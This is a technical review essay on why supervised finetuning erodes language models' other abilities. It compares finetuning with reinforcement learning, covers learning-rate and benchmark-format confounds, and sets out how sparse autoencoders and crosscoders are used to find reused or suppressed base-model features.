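# Why supervised finetuning makes language models brittle: reuse and suppression of base-model features

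## The capability loss and the two proposed mechanisms

Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a language model further on prompts paired with good answers, adjusting its weights until it gives those answers high probability. The base model is the model as it stood before this round of training. Developers use SFT to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, to make it refuse harmful requests, and to teach it to solve problems by reasoning step by step. The model often loses other abilities in the process. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small model that had already been instruction-tuned, on mathematics questions, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding. Even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp drop on those benchmarks.

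Some researchers call this loss brittleness, but the word can also mean sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses it in this second sense, for a model that gets a question wrong because of a typo or stray space that doesn't change the right answer. Padding prompts with characters such as quotation marks or newlines lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6% on average over six multiple-choice benchmarks, counting the worst padding on each. A model can be sensitive to wording without having lost any capability, and vice versa. In work on finetuning, brittleness means the loss of capabilities outside the finetuning data, and prompt sensitivity matters mainly because it can cause false alarms. A finetuned model that only has trouble with a benchmark's format will look as if it had lost the skill being tested.

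### Why the training loss permits forgetting

Training drives down a number, the loss. For SFT, Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, gives it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ its example answer, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the answer so far. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on exactly these tokens.

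In finetuning for reasoning, the example answer includes a chain of thought, which is a written derivation of the solution. *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (2026) uses a typical recipe, in which the target is the reasoning trace, a delimiter and the final answer, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. Traces are usually much longer than the final answers, so most of the training signal is about how to write out the reasoning.

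Every term in the SFT loss comes from a prompt in the dataset. If two settings of the weights give the example answers the same probabilities, their loss is identical, even if only one can still translate Portuguese. Because the same weights serve every prompt, an update that helps with algebra also shifts the model's behaviour on prompts outside the dataset, where the loss does not measure it. A developer can add a penalty for moving away from the base model, but plain SFT has none.

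How far SFT moves the model depends on the answers it imitates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes SFT as a pull towards a fixed outside distribution, which may lie far from anything the model would write itself. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains the model on its own outputs, weighted by a reward. Shenfeld and colleagues reproduced this contrast in a toy setting. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and clothing, then finetuned it on digits alone with a looser task, in which any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit. Many labellings satisfy that task equally well. SFT on an arbitrary labelling reduced the network's clothing recognition more than RL did, but SFT on the labelling closest to the network's own earlier predictions preserved more of it than RL.

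So the form of the loss does not by itself destroy capabilities, and forgetting, though common after SFT, is avoidable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) provides similar evidence from larger models. Training on worked solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from another family, than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as the teacher. After SFT, the Qwen model even beat its RL-trained counterparts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside the training domain.

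### Features and the dictionaries that recover them

None of this explains what changes inside the model. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, processes text in layers and carries a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it.

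A feature is a direction in this space that stands for some property of the text: that it is in French, say, or that a calculation has just gone wrong. Write $\phi_i$ for the vector of feature $i$ and $f_i$ for how strongly it fires on the current token. The activation is then a weighted sum,

$$a = \sum_i f_i\,\phi_i$$

with most of the $f_i$ at zero. This is a working hypothesis with known exceptions. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, who rely on it, mention the days of the week, which seem to need more than one dimension.

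A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, and language models appear to use far more features than they have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can do this. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was active on every input, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, it packed in more of them, no longer all at right angles. Representing more features than dimensions in this way, with overlapping directions, is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because when one feature is active, its neighbours appear slightly active too. Rare features interfere less because they are seldom active together. Elhage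 and colleagues were unsure how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, changing one feature can disturb others that are unrelated in meaning.

Superposition also means that inspecting individual neurons will not reveal the features. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used to pull features apart from nothing more than a model's unlabelled activations. An SAE has two halves, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out in the standard form. An encoder turns the activation into a long list of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

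$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, an estimate of $\phi_i$. Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The squared error term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term penalizes the total strength of all firing features, so the SAE learns to explain each activation with few of them, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Chopra used SAEs with between 16,384 and 262,144 features for a Gemma model whose residual stream has only 1,152 dimensions.

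The entries in such a dictionary may not be the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs it tried recovered only 7–9% of those features, while still accounting for about 71% of the variance. On real activations, SAEs with directions or firing patterns fixed at random scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. Good reconstruction and a plausible label are therefore weak evidence that any particular entry is one of the model's own features.

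### What "reuse" and "suppression" could mean

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, proposes that SFT on chains of thought has two separable effects. It repurposes features that the base and finetuned models share so that they support reasoning, and it suppresses features that only the base model uses. The paper concludes, from experiments that block each kind of change during training, that the new skill depends on the reuse but not on the suppression.

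If that is right, a better training method could keep the gain and avoid much of the damage. But "suppress" and "repurpose" are loose words, and their different readings call for different tests and different repairs. A little more notation helps. Masip and colleagues model a later layer's use of feature $i$ with a readout vector $r_i$. Expanding the activation into its features, what that layer receives is

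$$r_i^\top a = f_i\,(r_i^\top \phi_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(r_i^\top \phi_j)$$

The term before the sum is the signal from feature $i$, and the sum is interference from all the others.

Suppression might mean that the model no longer represents the feature. The vector $\phi_i$ has shrunk to zero, and no input text can restore it. Masip and colleagues call this vanishing. Adjusting later layers cannot repair it, because the information never reaches them.

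Alternatively, the model still represents the feature, but the feature fires less. $f_i$ is now low or zero on texts where it was high in the base model, though a suitable input would still make the feature fire. This is hard to distinguish from a shrunken vector because only the product $f_i\phi_i$ appears in the activations. A crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on both models at once, gives the two models a single shared value of $f_i$, so weaker firing and a weaker vector can both appear as a shorter decoder vector for the finetuned model.

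Alternatively, the feature may fire as before but no longer affect the output, because $r_i^\top\phi_i$ has changed or a later layer cancels the contribution. The feature's activations will not reveal this, so an investigator has to measure its downstream effect. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) measures such effects for a single token, selecting crosscoder features by their influence on the model's score for "wait", a word associated with a reasoning model stopping to reflect. If the feature keeps its full strength and only the readout is misaligned, realigning the readout should in principle restore the ability.

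Masip and colleagues tried that repair on a small image model that had learned ten classes of picture, two at a time. They rebuilt the classifier for each earlier pair from the current positions of its most important features. Accuracy recovered for the first pair but only marginally for the others, so most of the damage probably came from the features themselves fading. They tested only one model and treat the result as preliminary.

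A change in behaviour is not enough to tell which of these has happened. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 after direct preference optimisation, which, unlike SFT, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model produced less toxic text, but the internal vectors that promote toxicity had barely changed and could still elicit it.

Reuse can also do damage if it changes the feature's direction. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* reports that Qwen models finetuned on the outputs of a stronger reasoner represent reasoning features in markedly different directions from their base models. If $\phi_i$ rotates and the layers that use it do not adjust, those layers receive a distorted signal. If $\phi_i$ rotates towards another feature, both features become harder to read.

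The feature may also keep its direction but start to fire in new contexts. A possible example is a direction that *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* found in base Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it to the activations of the reasoning model derived from that base model induces backtracking, in which the model goes back over a step. If finetuning did reuse the direction this way, the components that already read it, whatever their original function, now receive its signal in new contexts. Every feature that overlaps with it also receives more interference, through the sum in the formula above. This interference probably does the most damage to weakly represented features that overlap heavily with others. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) found the largest losses among such features in an artificial setting with known features.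 Strongly represented features lost less, even when they shared their directions with many others.

The theory available so far does not fully fit the workshop paper's emphasis on base-only features. In the simplified model that Masip and colleagues analyse, a feature that is inactive on the new task receives no gradient, so training does not change it. Forgetting is worst for features that both tasks activate and use in conflicting ways. By that reasoning, reuse should be more dangerous than suppression, and a feature that never activates on mathematical text should survive finetuning on it. If SFT suppresses such a feature anyway, something outside the simplest model must be responsible. One candidate is weight decay, which routinely shrinks weights during training. Another is depth, because changes in early layers alter what later layers can represent, and in the deeper versions of the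 toy model even tasks with no shared features harmed each other somewhat. It is also possible that many base-only features do activate on reasoning text and interfere with the task.

### The questions in order

Someone with a base model and its finetuned version has six questions to answer, and the order matters because each answer limits what the next one can mean.

1. What did the model lose? A lower score may reflect a new output format or a longer style of answer, with the ability intact.

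2. Which features changed between the two models, and in which of the senses above?

3. Are those changes real? Given how poorly SAEs recover known features, some apparent differences will be products of the dictionary.

4. Which of the changes does the new skill need? Correlation is not enough here, and the investigator has to intervene on the features.

5. Which of the changes caused the loss? This needs its own experiment. Showing that reasoning survives without suppression does not show that suppression is what damaged everything else.

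6. Is the lost ability hidden or gone? The answer may depend on how long training ran. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, finetuned small transformers on an artificial grammar with some of its rules removed. The models soon stopped producing the removed rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact until training had run for orders of magnitude more steps.

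## Measuring what was lost and ruling out simpler causes

Before explaining how SFT changed a model's features, an investigator needs to show that the model lost some ability, because some apparent losses have simpler causes. In the basic experiment, the investigator finetunes several copies of one base model on a target task, each at a different learning rate (the setting that scales every weight update), and trains another copy on the same task by RL, with a checker that rewards correct answers. The investigator then tests every copy on the target task and on a wide range of tasks not used in training. If the RL copy learns the target task and keeps its other abilities, then learning the task did not require losing them.

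Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reduce the result to two numbers. Write $A(\pi, \mathcal{T})$ for the accuracy of model $\pi$ on task $\mathcal{T}$, $\pi_0$ for the base model and $\pi_1$ for the trained one. The gain on the target task and the average drop on $M$ other tasks are

$$\Delta_g = A(\pi_1, \mathcal{T}) - A(\pi_0, \mathcal{T}), \qquad \Delta_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[A(\pi_0, \mathcal{T}'_j) - A(\pi_1, \mathcal{T}'_j)\right]$$

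An average score can hide large losses on individual tasks, so the individual scores matter too. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) tested Llama3-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, before and after SFT on LIMO, a small set of worked mathematics solutions. The model's score fell by 12% in engineering and 5.7% in physics, but only 0.1% in business. A test suite limited to business and history questions would have shown almost no loss.

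### SFT compared with reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues ran the comparison on four instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 2.5. The target tasks were IFEval (following checkable instructions about the form of an answer), MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge) and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). After training a model on one of these, they tested it on the other two, on competition mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. They took the SFT answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and removed the wrong ones. For RL, they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group.

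For the two larger models the results, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
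| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In five of the six cases, SFT lowered performance on other tasks by more than it raised it on the target task. SFT did beat RL at instruction following, so RL sometimes preserved other abilities but improved less on the target task.

GRPO differs from SFT in three ways, and Chen and colleagues tried to find out which one protects the model from forgetting. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from the base model, but removing the penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval. GRPO also weights each answer by how it compares with the rest of its group. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without that weighting, learned less but in most cases forgot about as little. The remaining difference is the training data, which in RL is on-policy, meaning that the model itself generates it during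 training.

Self-generated training text seems to reduce forgetting when it is regenerated as the model changes. A single batch written before training was not enough for Llama 3.2 1B, which lost 34.6 points after SFT on its own correct MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 points after SFT on the 70B model's answers. But when Qwen models wrote fresh answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data), SFT on those answers reached about the same target accuracy as ordinary SFT, with little or no more forgetting than GRPO.

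Shenfeld and colleagues explain RL's advantage by closeness to the base model. Many different models solve a new task equally well, and RL tends to find one whose outputs stay near those of the base model. They measure the distance on the new task's prompts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_1) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}\right]$$

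which is large when the trained model gives low probability to answers that the base model would have written. They report that it predicts forgetting well, mostly on synthetic tasks. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their two smallest models, three tasks and three training methods. Part of the weakness may come from pooling tasks whose divergences differ greatly in scale. SFT on Countdown moved Llama 3.2 1B by 1,255 and cost it 24 points, while SFT on MMLU moved it by 48 and cost it 29. Within one task the measure did separate RL from SFT, but it did not reliably rank the two kinds of SFT. It is a cheap warning sign, and no replacement for testing the other abilities directly.

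Huan and colleagues (2025) reported a similar contrast in transfer. RL on mathematics can improve a model in other domains, while SFT on mathematics mostly improves mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reused their training problems and found that RL on the same data changed the performance of Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. An RL model is still a useful comparison, but investigators have to test it for forgetting too.

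### Losses reported in 2026

Papers that propose repairs for finetuned models have to measure the damage first, and their measurements cover more models than the controlled comparisons do. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) finetuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested each finetuned model on nine unrelated benchmarks. At least one benchmark collapsed in 13 of the 14 runs. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by three points or more, 55 rose by at least that much and 41 stayed in between. A run counts toward the 13 if any of its nine benchmarks collapsed, so that figure is compatible with finetuning that helped more often than it hurt.

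In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 finetuned models with their parents and found an average fall of 33.2 points in general capability scores. They tested eight popular mathematics models, eight coding models and three models they had trained to estimate the nutritional content of meals. The average gives equal weight to 11 test results, and the two from the nutrition models are by far the worst. One of those models responds to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate. Without the two nutrition results, the average fall is still 23.7 points. The loss can be much larger for individual models, such as a 14-billion-parameter coding model that lost 73.4 points on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering.

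Finetuning can make reasoning models stop producing valid reasoning traces. These models write a trace between special delimiters before they answer, but developers often finetune them further on question-and-answer data without traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) finetuned four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate trace. They measured how often the models still produced a trace that was complete, non-empty and separable from the answer. This rate could fall quickly while final answers stayed plausible.

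Twist and colleagues also computed accuracy on only the responses that had a valid trace, to separate worse reasoning from absent reasoning. In several settings this accuracy stayed high while the rate of valid traces fell sharply. They take this as evidence that the model can still reason but does so less often. But the questions on which a model still writes a valid trace may be easier than the rest, which would inflate this accuracy. Measuring the base model's accuracy on the same questions would test for that.

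### Too high a learning rate

Most comparisons test one SFT recipe against one RL recipe, and the SFT runs may have taken steps that were too large. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, finetuned models at several learning rates on clinical calculations and on matching products to search queries. Lowering the rate to $10^{-6}$ preserved much more of the models' instruction following, mathematics and coding, usually with similar scores on the target task. Several earlier papers that reported severe forgetting used rates of $5\times10^{-6}$ or $2\times10^{-5}$.

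Lin and colleagues support this with a bound. Let $L$ be the expected negative log-probability that the model assigns to a body of text. For a fixed improvement $\Delta_\star$ on the target text, they show under certain assumptions that the rise in $L$ on general text satisfies

$$\Delta L_{\text{general}} \le k_1\,\Delta_\star + k_2\,\Delta_\star^2\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each training step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term. The first term does not contain $\lambda$, so the bound leaves room for some loss however small the steps are. In their experiments too, a low rate did not always remove the loss, and in some cases it gave up part of the target score.

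The largest safe step also shrinks as the number of low-probability tokens in the training answers grows, in proportion to one over the square root of that number. Written-out solutions contain more of these tokens than bare labels do, so the largest safe step should be smaller for reasoning data. On the product-matching task, models trained only on labels did about as well at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ as at $10^{-6}$, whereas models trained on reasoning plus labels did better at the lower rate.

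Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tested the objection on Chen and colleagues' most severe case, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. With a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and 128 examples per update, SFT gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 on other tasks. When they changed only these two settings, to $10^{-5}$ and 16 examples, SFT gained 12.1 points on MMLU and 0.55 on the other tasks. RL gained 12.0 points on MMLU and lost 1.2 on the other tasks, so SFT's apparent disadvantage disappeared in this case.

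The learning rate used in the original experiment is somewhat uncertain. Chen and colleagues' appendix gives $5\times10^{-6}$ for the 8B model, while Joshi and colleagues took $5\times10^{-5}$ from the released training script. Their rerun at the script's value lost nearly as much as the original, which suggests that the original experiment used that value too.

The two groups also disagree about whether a model can still learn the task at a lower learning rate. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced forgetting, but the model still fell short on the target task, even after ten epochs instead of two. Joshi and colleagues also cut the batch size, which gives the model more updates per epoch and may explain some of the difference. The training answers in these tests differed too, since Chen and colleagues used self-generated answers and Joshi and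 colleagues used the 70B model's.

Tuning SFT does not always close its gap with RL. When Joshi and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, tuning reduced SFT's drop in performance elsewhere from 24.0 to 2.7 points, but the RL-trained model learned more and lost only 0.1. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on bar exam questions, the best compromise they found for SFT still lost 9.9 points elsewhere, and 19 in mathematics.

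For long chains of thought, lowering the learning rate can even be misleading. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the short training protocol of Huan and colleagues by finetuning Qwen3-14B-Base for one epoch on about 20,000 worked mathematics problems. Mathematics improved, while instruction following and open-ended answers got worse. Transfer to other domains was weaker still at a lower learning rate. When they trained for eight epochs, many of the other scores dipped and then recovered. IFEval ended at 68.9%, above the base model's 64.2%, and GPQA-Diamond rose from 44.1% to 63.3%. A loss measured after one epoch may therefore be temporary. Not every score recovered, however. InternLM2.5-20B-Base finished below its starting point on IFEval, and safety got worse.

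An investigator should vary the learning rate, batch size and length of training, and compare checkpoints with similar target scores. If one of them keeps most of the abilities that the original run lost, the original training settings caused most of the loss. Measuring how far the weights moved is a poor substitute for this comparison. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of weight movement and saw no noticeable difference between SFT runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* that SFT moves weights much further than RL does at the same learning rate, but this difference may not explain forgetting.

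The sweep can also supply a good control for the feature comparison. If two finetuned models have equal target scores but one forgot much more than the other, a feature change that appears equally in both cannot by itself explain the difference.

### Answer format and scores near chance

A scorer can reject a correct answer because it is in the wrong format. Joshi and colleagues split their benchmarks into those that require free-form writing, such as code and mathematics, and those that offer fixed options. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on the first group and only 3 to 8 points on the second. We would expect this gap if the models kept their knowledge but had trouble producing it in a usable form. The gap doesn't prove this, because the two groups test different abilities. Joshi and colleagues suggest using multiple-choice versions of the same tests to distinguish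 lost knowledge from trouble with format.

A more direct check is to read a sample of the failed answers and rescore both models with a scorer that accepts more answer formats. If the finetuned model's rejected outputs contain correct answers, the format caused at least part of the drop. For code, Joshi and colleagues ran the generated programs, because the default scorer for one benchmark penalizes harmless formatting differences.

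Unfinished answers need to be counted separately from wrong ones. Ren and colleagues found that responses got much longer early in training, and that scores tended to be lowest when responses were longest. They allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Under a tighter limit, some of those long answers would have counted as failures only because they were cut off.

Sometimes the ability a model loses is following formatting instructions. On MathIF, a test that combines mathematics problems with such instructions, Tang and colleagues found that finetuned mathematics models solved more problems than their parent models (65.0% against 40.6%) but followed the formatting instructions far less often (21.3% against 50.1%). One model solved a problem correctly but used a capital letter when the prompt specified lowercase. This is a real loss for the user, but it is no reason to look for suppressed mathematical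 knowledge in that model.

A benchmark is a poor measure of loss when either the base model or the finetuned model scores at chance. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. InternLM2.5-20B-Base scored 20.9% in Ren and colleagues' tests. Finetuning could hardly have lowered that score further, even if it damaged the model's grasp of science, so an unchanged score would not have shown whether the model retained its knowledge. It is safest to leave out benchmarks on which the base model does not clearly beat guessing. If only the finetuned model scores at chance, the drop is a lower bound on the damage, and two finetuned models that both score 25% may have lost very different amounts of ability.

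Small samples can also produce apparent losses. Twist and colleagues used 256 questions per benchmark at each checkpoint, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about three points. Abro and Tahir found that scores drifted by about one point between repeated measurements, so they ignored changes smaller than three points.

### A teacher unlike the student

SFT may also cause a loss because the example answers come from a model that solves problems differently. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* has a theorem about this. It treats an answer as two choices: the model first picks a strategy $z$, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then carries it out. The probability of each strategy depends on a fixed vector $\phi(x)$ that describes the prompt. The overlap between a new prompt $x'$ and a training prompt $x_i$ is

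$$c(x', x_i) = \frac{\langle \phi(x'), \phi(x_i) \rangle}{\lVert \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}$$

and the support for strategy $z$ on the new prompt is the total overlap with those training prompts on which the teacher demonstrated $z$:

$$s(z) = \sum_{i\,:\,z_i = z} c(x', x_i)$$

By the theorem, a model trained with SFT to convergence gives nonzero probability on $x'$ only to the strategy with the highest support, or to several if they tie. Making the demonstrated strategies more likely can always lower the SFT loss a little further, so any lead in support keeps growing until every strategy with less support has zero probability.

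RL follows a similar rule but counts support differently. In RL, a training prompt supports every strategy that solves it, whether or not anyone demonstrated that strategy, and the strategies tied for the most support keep their relative probabilities from the base model. Suppose that three training problems overlap equally with a new one, that algebra and search both solve all three, and that the teacher always used algebra. If only search solves the new problem, the SFT model will certainly fail it. The RL model has equal support for both strategies, so it tries search as often, relative to algebra, as the base model did. But if search had failed on one of the three training problems, algebra would have had more support, and RL would have eliminated search too.

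Real training runs stop well before convergence, and the proof assumes that training prompts do not overlap, so the theorem is best read as describing a tendency. Under the theorem, SFT can still do well on a new task if the demonstrated strategies happen to suit it. The Qwen model that beat its RL-trained counterparts on GPQA-Diamond after SFT therefore contradicts the general claim that SFT transfers worse than RL, but is consistent with the theorem.

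*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* attributes that result to the match between a Qwen teacher and a Qwen student, but the cause is less clear. The Gemma student that forgot more had already been instruction-tuned and the Qwen student had not, and SFT used a learning rate 50 times that of RL. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that sharing a model family with the teacher doesn't generally protect a student from forgetting. Their teacher was a Llama model, yet the 8B Llama student lost more than the 7B Qwen student on all three tasks.

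A cleaner test would keep the student, the problems and the learning rate fixed and vary only the source of the answers. One source would be the student itself, with its answers regenerated regularly during training. If how much capability the student loses depends heavily on the source, the demonstrations are a large part of the cause.

Even then, the features could be intact. The theorem assumes that $\phi(x)$ never changes, so in its setting SFT removes a strategy only by changing the weights that choose among strategies. A real model could likewise fail tests it used to pass while still representing everything it did before. Test scores alone are not enough to distinguish that case from one in which the features have changed, so the next step is to compare the two models' activations.

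## Sorting features with a crosscoder

Separate SAEs trained on the base model and the finetuned model each learn their own dictionary, and there is no simple way to match entries between the two. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single dictionary for both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, and its base model.

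### Collecting activations and training

The investigator first picks a layer. Lindsey and colleagues used the middle one, and several later groups did the same, but this is only a convention, and the damage may be in another layer. In the image model that Masip and colleagues studied, the important features faded near the output but grew stronger in two earlier layers. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, chose the layer by experiment. They trained a simple classifier at every layer to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, then ran the crosscoder on the average of the layer where the classifier worked best and the two layers next to it. Someone studying forgetting could do the same with a classifier for the lost ability.

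The investigator then runs both models on the same text and records a pair of activation vectors at each token. The crosscoder can only find features that fire on this text, so the text needs to include both mathematical reasoning, to capture the new skill, and web text, to capture more of what the model may have forgotten. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* mixes 200 million tokens of reasoning traces with 200 million tokens of general text. It also makes sense to add text that resembles the benchmarks on which the score fell.

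Write $a^B$ and $a^F$ for the activations of the base and finetuned models on the same token. The crosscoder encodes both into one list of feature strengths,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^B a^B + W_{\text{enc}}^F a^F + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

and a separate decoder for each model rebuilds that model's activation from the shared list:

$$\hat a^B = W_{\text{dec}}^B f + b^B, \qquad \hat a^F = W_{\text{dec}}^F f + b^F$$

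Column $i$ of each decoder is the vector for feature $i$ in that model, written $d_i^B$ or $d_i^F$. Training minimises

$$\lVert a^B - \hat a^B \rVert^2 + \lVert a^F - \hat a^F \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^B \rVert + \lVert d_i^F \rVert\right)$$

Unlike the SAE loss above, the crosscoder loss multiplies each feature's strength in the sparsity penalty by the lengths of its two decoder vectors. Without those lengths, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector.

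The penalty adds the two lengths, which encourages features that belong to one model only. Suppose a concept has a vector of length 1 in each model. A single shared feature adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty per unit of strength, and two separate features, one for each model, add the same total. If the penalty instead treated the two vectors as one long vector, the shared feature would add only $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, and training would favour merging the separate features. Adding the lengths also pushes a short vector all the way to zero with constant pressure, whereas the pressure from the combined length weakens as the vector shrinks. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that the combined version produces no model-specific features.

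### The norm ratio

The investigator now sorts the features by how much of their total decoder length belongs to the finetuned model:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^F \rVert}{\lVert d_i^B \rVert + \lVert d_i^F \rVert}$$

If a feature's vector has length 1.8 in the base model and 0.2 in the finetuned model, the ratio is $0.2/(1.8 + 0.2) = 0.1$. The feature helps reconstruct the base model's activations but contributes little to the finetuned model's, so it counts as base-only. If both lengths are 1.0, the ratio is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. A ratio near 1 means the feature is finetuned-only. Some papers, such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), put the base model's length in the numerator instead, so a base-only feature scores near 1.

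The ratio is only meaningful if the two models' activations have similar overall size. If finetuning doubled every activation, an otherwise unchanged feature would score $2/3$. For this kind of comparison, Sinha and colleagues normalised both models' activations before training the crosscoder.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the ratios fell into three obvious clusters. Out of a million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model (about half a percent each). The clusters aren't always this distinct in other models, and there is no standard cutoff. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues counted a feature as model-specific only if its ratio was below 0.05 or above 0.95. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares two models of different architecture, initially used 0.3 and 0.7. A feature with a ratio of 0.1 would be base-only under these wider cutoffs but shared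 under Mishra-Sharma's.

"Base-only" is also a strong term for that feature, since its vector in the finetuned model is still a ninth as long as in the base model. Whether later layers can still read it depends on the amount of interference from other features, which the ratio doesn't measure.

Sorting produces a list of numbered features but doesn't show what each one does. The usual next step is to read the passages on which each feature fires most strongly. This often fails, and Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features they found.

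### Changes of direction

The norm ratio compares the lengths of a feature's vectors in the two models and ignores their directions. A feature whose vector is $(1, 0)$ in the base model and $(0, 1)$ in the finetuned model has length 1 in both, so its ratio is 0.5 and it counts as shared, although it has turned by 90 degrees. A later layer that reads the first coordinate gets a signal of 1 from the base model and 0 from the finetuned one.

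The remedy is to compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as well:

$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{d_i^B \cdot d_i^F}{\lVert d_i^B \rVert\,\lVert d_i^F \rVert}$$

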